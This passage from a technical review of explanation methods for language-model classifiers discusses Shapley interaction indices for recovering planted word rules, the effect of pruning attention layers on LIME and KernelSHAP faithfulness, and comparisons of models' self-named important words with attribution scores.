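Computed on probabilities, $I_{ij}(S)$ is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.5 = −0.4 for the classifier that needs only "dull" or "lifeless", and 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.4 for the one that needs both "not" and "good". A negative value means that the words can replace each other, and a positive value means that they work only together. Single Shapley values cannot show this difference. The Shapley interaction index averages $I_{ij}(S)$ over different sets $S$. To reduce the number of model runs, Delaunay computes the index only for the highest-scored words, using at most 64 altered texts.

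The next table shows how often the analysis recovered the complete rule, meaning the right words with the right sign. The last two columns use only the full text as context instead of averaging over sets.

| Rule | Index, probabilities | Index, log-odds | Full text only, probabilities | Full text only, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 82% | 100% | 79% | 89% |
| Any of three | 57% | 89% | 4% | 4% |
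| Both of two | 100% | 92% | 96% | 92% |

With either-or rules, one code word is enough to raise the probability to about 0.97. A second can then add at most 0.03, and ordinary words may cause changes of that size by chance. In log-odds, going from 0.97 to 0.999 is a much more noticeable change, from 3.5 to 6.9. Converting to log-odds is not enough by itself, however. The third code word is always present in the full text, and using only the full text gives a recovery rate of 4% for that rule on either scale. The index works because it also uses texts in which the third word is missing.

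Log-odds are slightly worse than probabilities for the rule that needs both words. Unless both words are present, the probability is close to 0, where converting to log-odds magnifies meaningless changes. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, as much as a rise from 0.5 to 0.91. A user who doesn't know which kind of rule a model follows could compute both the probability and log-odds versions, since the second requires no additional runs.

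### Models with attention layers removed

Many people run language models in a reduced form to save memory and time. Tropeano and colleagues tested how one kind of reduction, removing whole attention layers, affects explanations. They used five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (Mistral, Llama-2, Llama-3 and two sizes of Qwen-3) and eight datasets of questions, sentiment and inference. They removed up to 16 of the 32 or 36 attention layers, starting with those that changed their input least. They then explained the predictions with LIME and KernelSHAP, using three random seeds, and measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency for rationales of 10% to 50% of the tokens.

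Removing up to eight layers lowered accuracy by less than 0.06 in most cases but harmed the explanations more. Tropeano and colleagues judge that the explanations became less faithful in 67 of the 80 combinations of model, dataset and method. Faithfulness fell in all 48 combinations with Mistral and the Qwen models, but in only about half of those with Llama-3. The table gives some of LIME's results on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about a passage.

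| Model | Layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0 | 0.777 | 0.282 | 0.092 |
| | 8 | 0.765 | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| | 16 | 0.646 | −0.004 | −0.042 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0.836 | 0.344 | 0.145 |
| | 8 | 0.830 | 0.316 | 0.157 |
| | 16 | 0.501 | −0.003 | 0.053 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 0.821 | 0.384 | 0.127 |
| | 1 | 0.820 | 0.088 | 0.349 |
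| | 4 | 0.822 | 0.342 | 0.125 |
| | 16 | 0.807 | 0.373 | 0.110 |

Removing eight layers from Llama-2 barely reduces its accuracy but cuts its comprehensiveness score by more than half. Mistral with 16 layers removed performs at chance level, so its low score is expected because there is little left to explain.

It is less clear that LIME describes the reduced models worse, because sufficiency often falls along with comprehensiveness, and lower sufficiency is better. Tropeano and colleagues point to the reduced models' lower confidence as a common cause. Lower confidence reduces the maximum comprehensiveness any explanation can reach. Normalised AOPC corrects for such limits, but the study compares raw scores.

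When one layer is removed from Llama-3, comprehensiveness falls from 0.384 to 0.088, but with four removed it is back at 0.342. The four include the layer removed first, so that layer can't be essential for the explanations. Comprehensiveness also dips, less sharply, on four other datasets. A fault in the run with one layer removed would explain this as well as any property of the model. Tropeano and colleagues interpret such jumps as instability, which they find mostly on datasets whose labels are one or two tokens long. Longer labels average out some of the noise.

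LIME's agreement with human annotators declined only slightly as more layers were removed. Four annotators marked 23 texts per dataset between them, but their marks are a weak standard for most of the datasets, because agreement among them was high on only one, moderate on two and generally low on the other five. Still, anyone who has tested an attribution method on a full model should test it again on the reduced version, because neither accuracy nor how the rationales look will show whether the deletion scores have changed.

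### Words that the model names itself

Unlike BERT, a language model that writes text can generate its own explanation of which words mattered. Huang and colleagues ran an early test of this with ChatGPT on 100 sentences from SST. They had the model either score every word from −1 to 1 and then predict the label, or predict first and explain afterwards. Only the second order resembles a post-hoc explanation, because in the first the scores are part of the input to the prediction. The table compares these self-explanations with occlusion and LIME.

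| Order | Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Label changes without the top word (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first | Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 18% |
| | LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 13% |
| | Self-explanation | 0.19 | 0.25 | 16% |
| Label first | Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% |
| | LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% |
| | Self-explanation | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% |

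No method is clearly best, even when ChatGPT is asked only for the most important words, which is closer to how it explains itself unprompted. The three methods nevertheless picked quite different words. Huang and colleagues note that the self-explanation could replace LIME with less computation, because ChatGPT produces it along with the prediction. But the comparison has no random baseline, and they acknowledge that the rounded confidences make the grades so coarse that three poor explanations could also have tied.

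ChatGPT's word scores are also open to doubt because it tended to reuse numbers from the scored sentences given as examples in its prompt. If "the" had a score of 0.163 in an example, it was likely to get 0.163 in the new sentence. A copied score doesn't measure how the word affected ChatGPT's own prediction.

Later work has applied the same idea to other kinds of input, including financial tables in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), which measures how closely the features a model names match those with high SHAP values for that model. The four models did poorly on the tasks, which included predicting bankruptcy and loan repayment. Their average area under the ROC curve was 0.53 to 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing. Any agreement or disagreement between the two kinds of explanation is therefore weak evidence about classifiers that work.

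*From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) uses long classroom transcripts that the models rate for teaching quality. It compares a language model's own ranking of the sentences with SHAP scores by deleting sentences under matched conditions. The SHAP scores explain a different, pretrained model, so a gap between the two rankings could reflect differences between the models as well as between the explanation methods.

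Delaunay's audit has the same weakness. Gemma4-8B named the words behind its decisions on the patient notes, and 52.5% of them were in the sentences with warning signs. For the attribution methods on the four smaller decision models, 48% to 57% of the top words were in those sentences. Self-named words therefore look about as sensible as Shapley values, but the figures describe different models, and a word's presence in a warning-sign sentence does not show that the model used it. Self-naming is faster, adding about 0.4 seconds to Gemma4-8B's answer on the three-way question, while KernelSHAP takes minutes to explain the same kind of answer. The planted code words would allow a fairer test, in which one model names its reasons and is also explained with KernelSHAP, on a rule it has been shown to follow.
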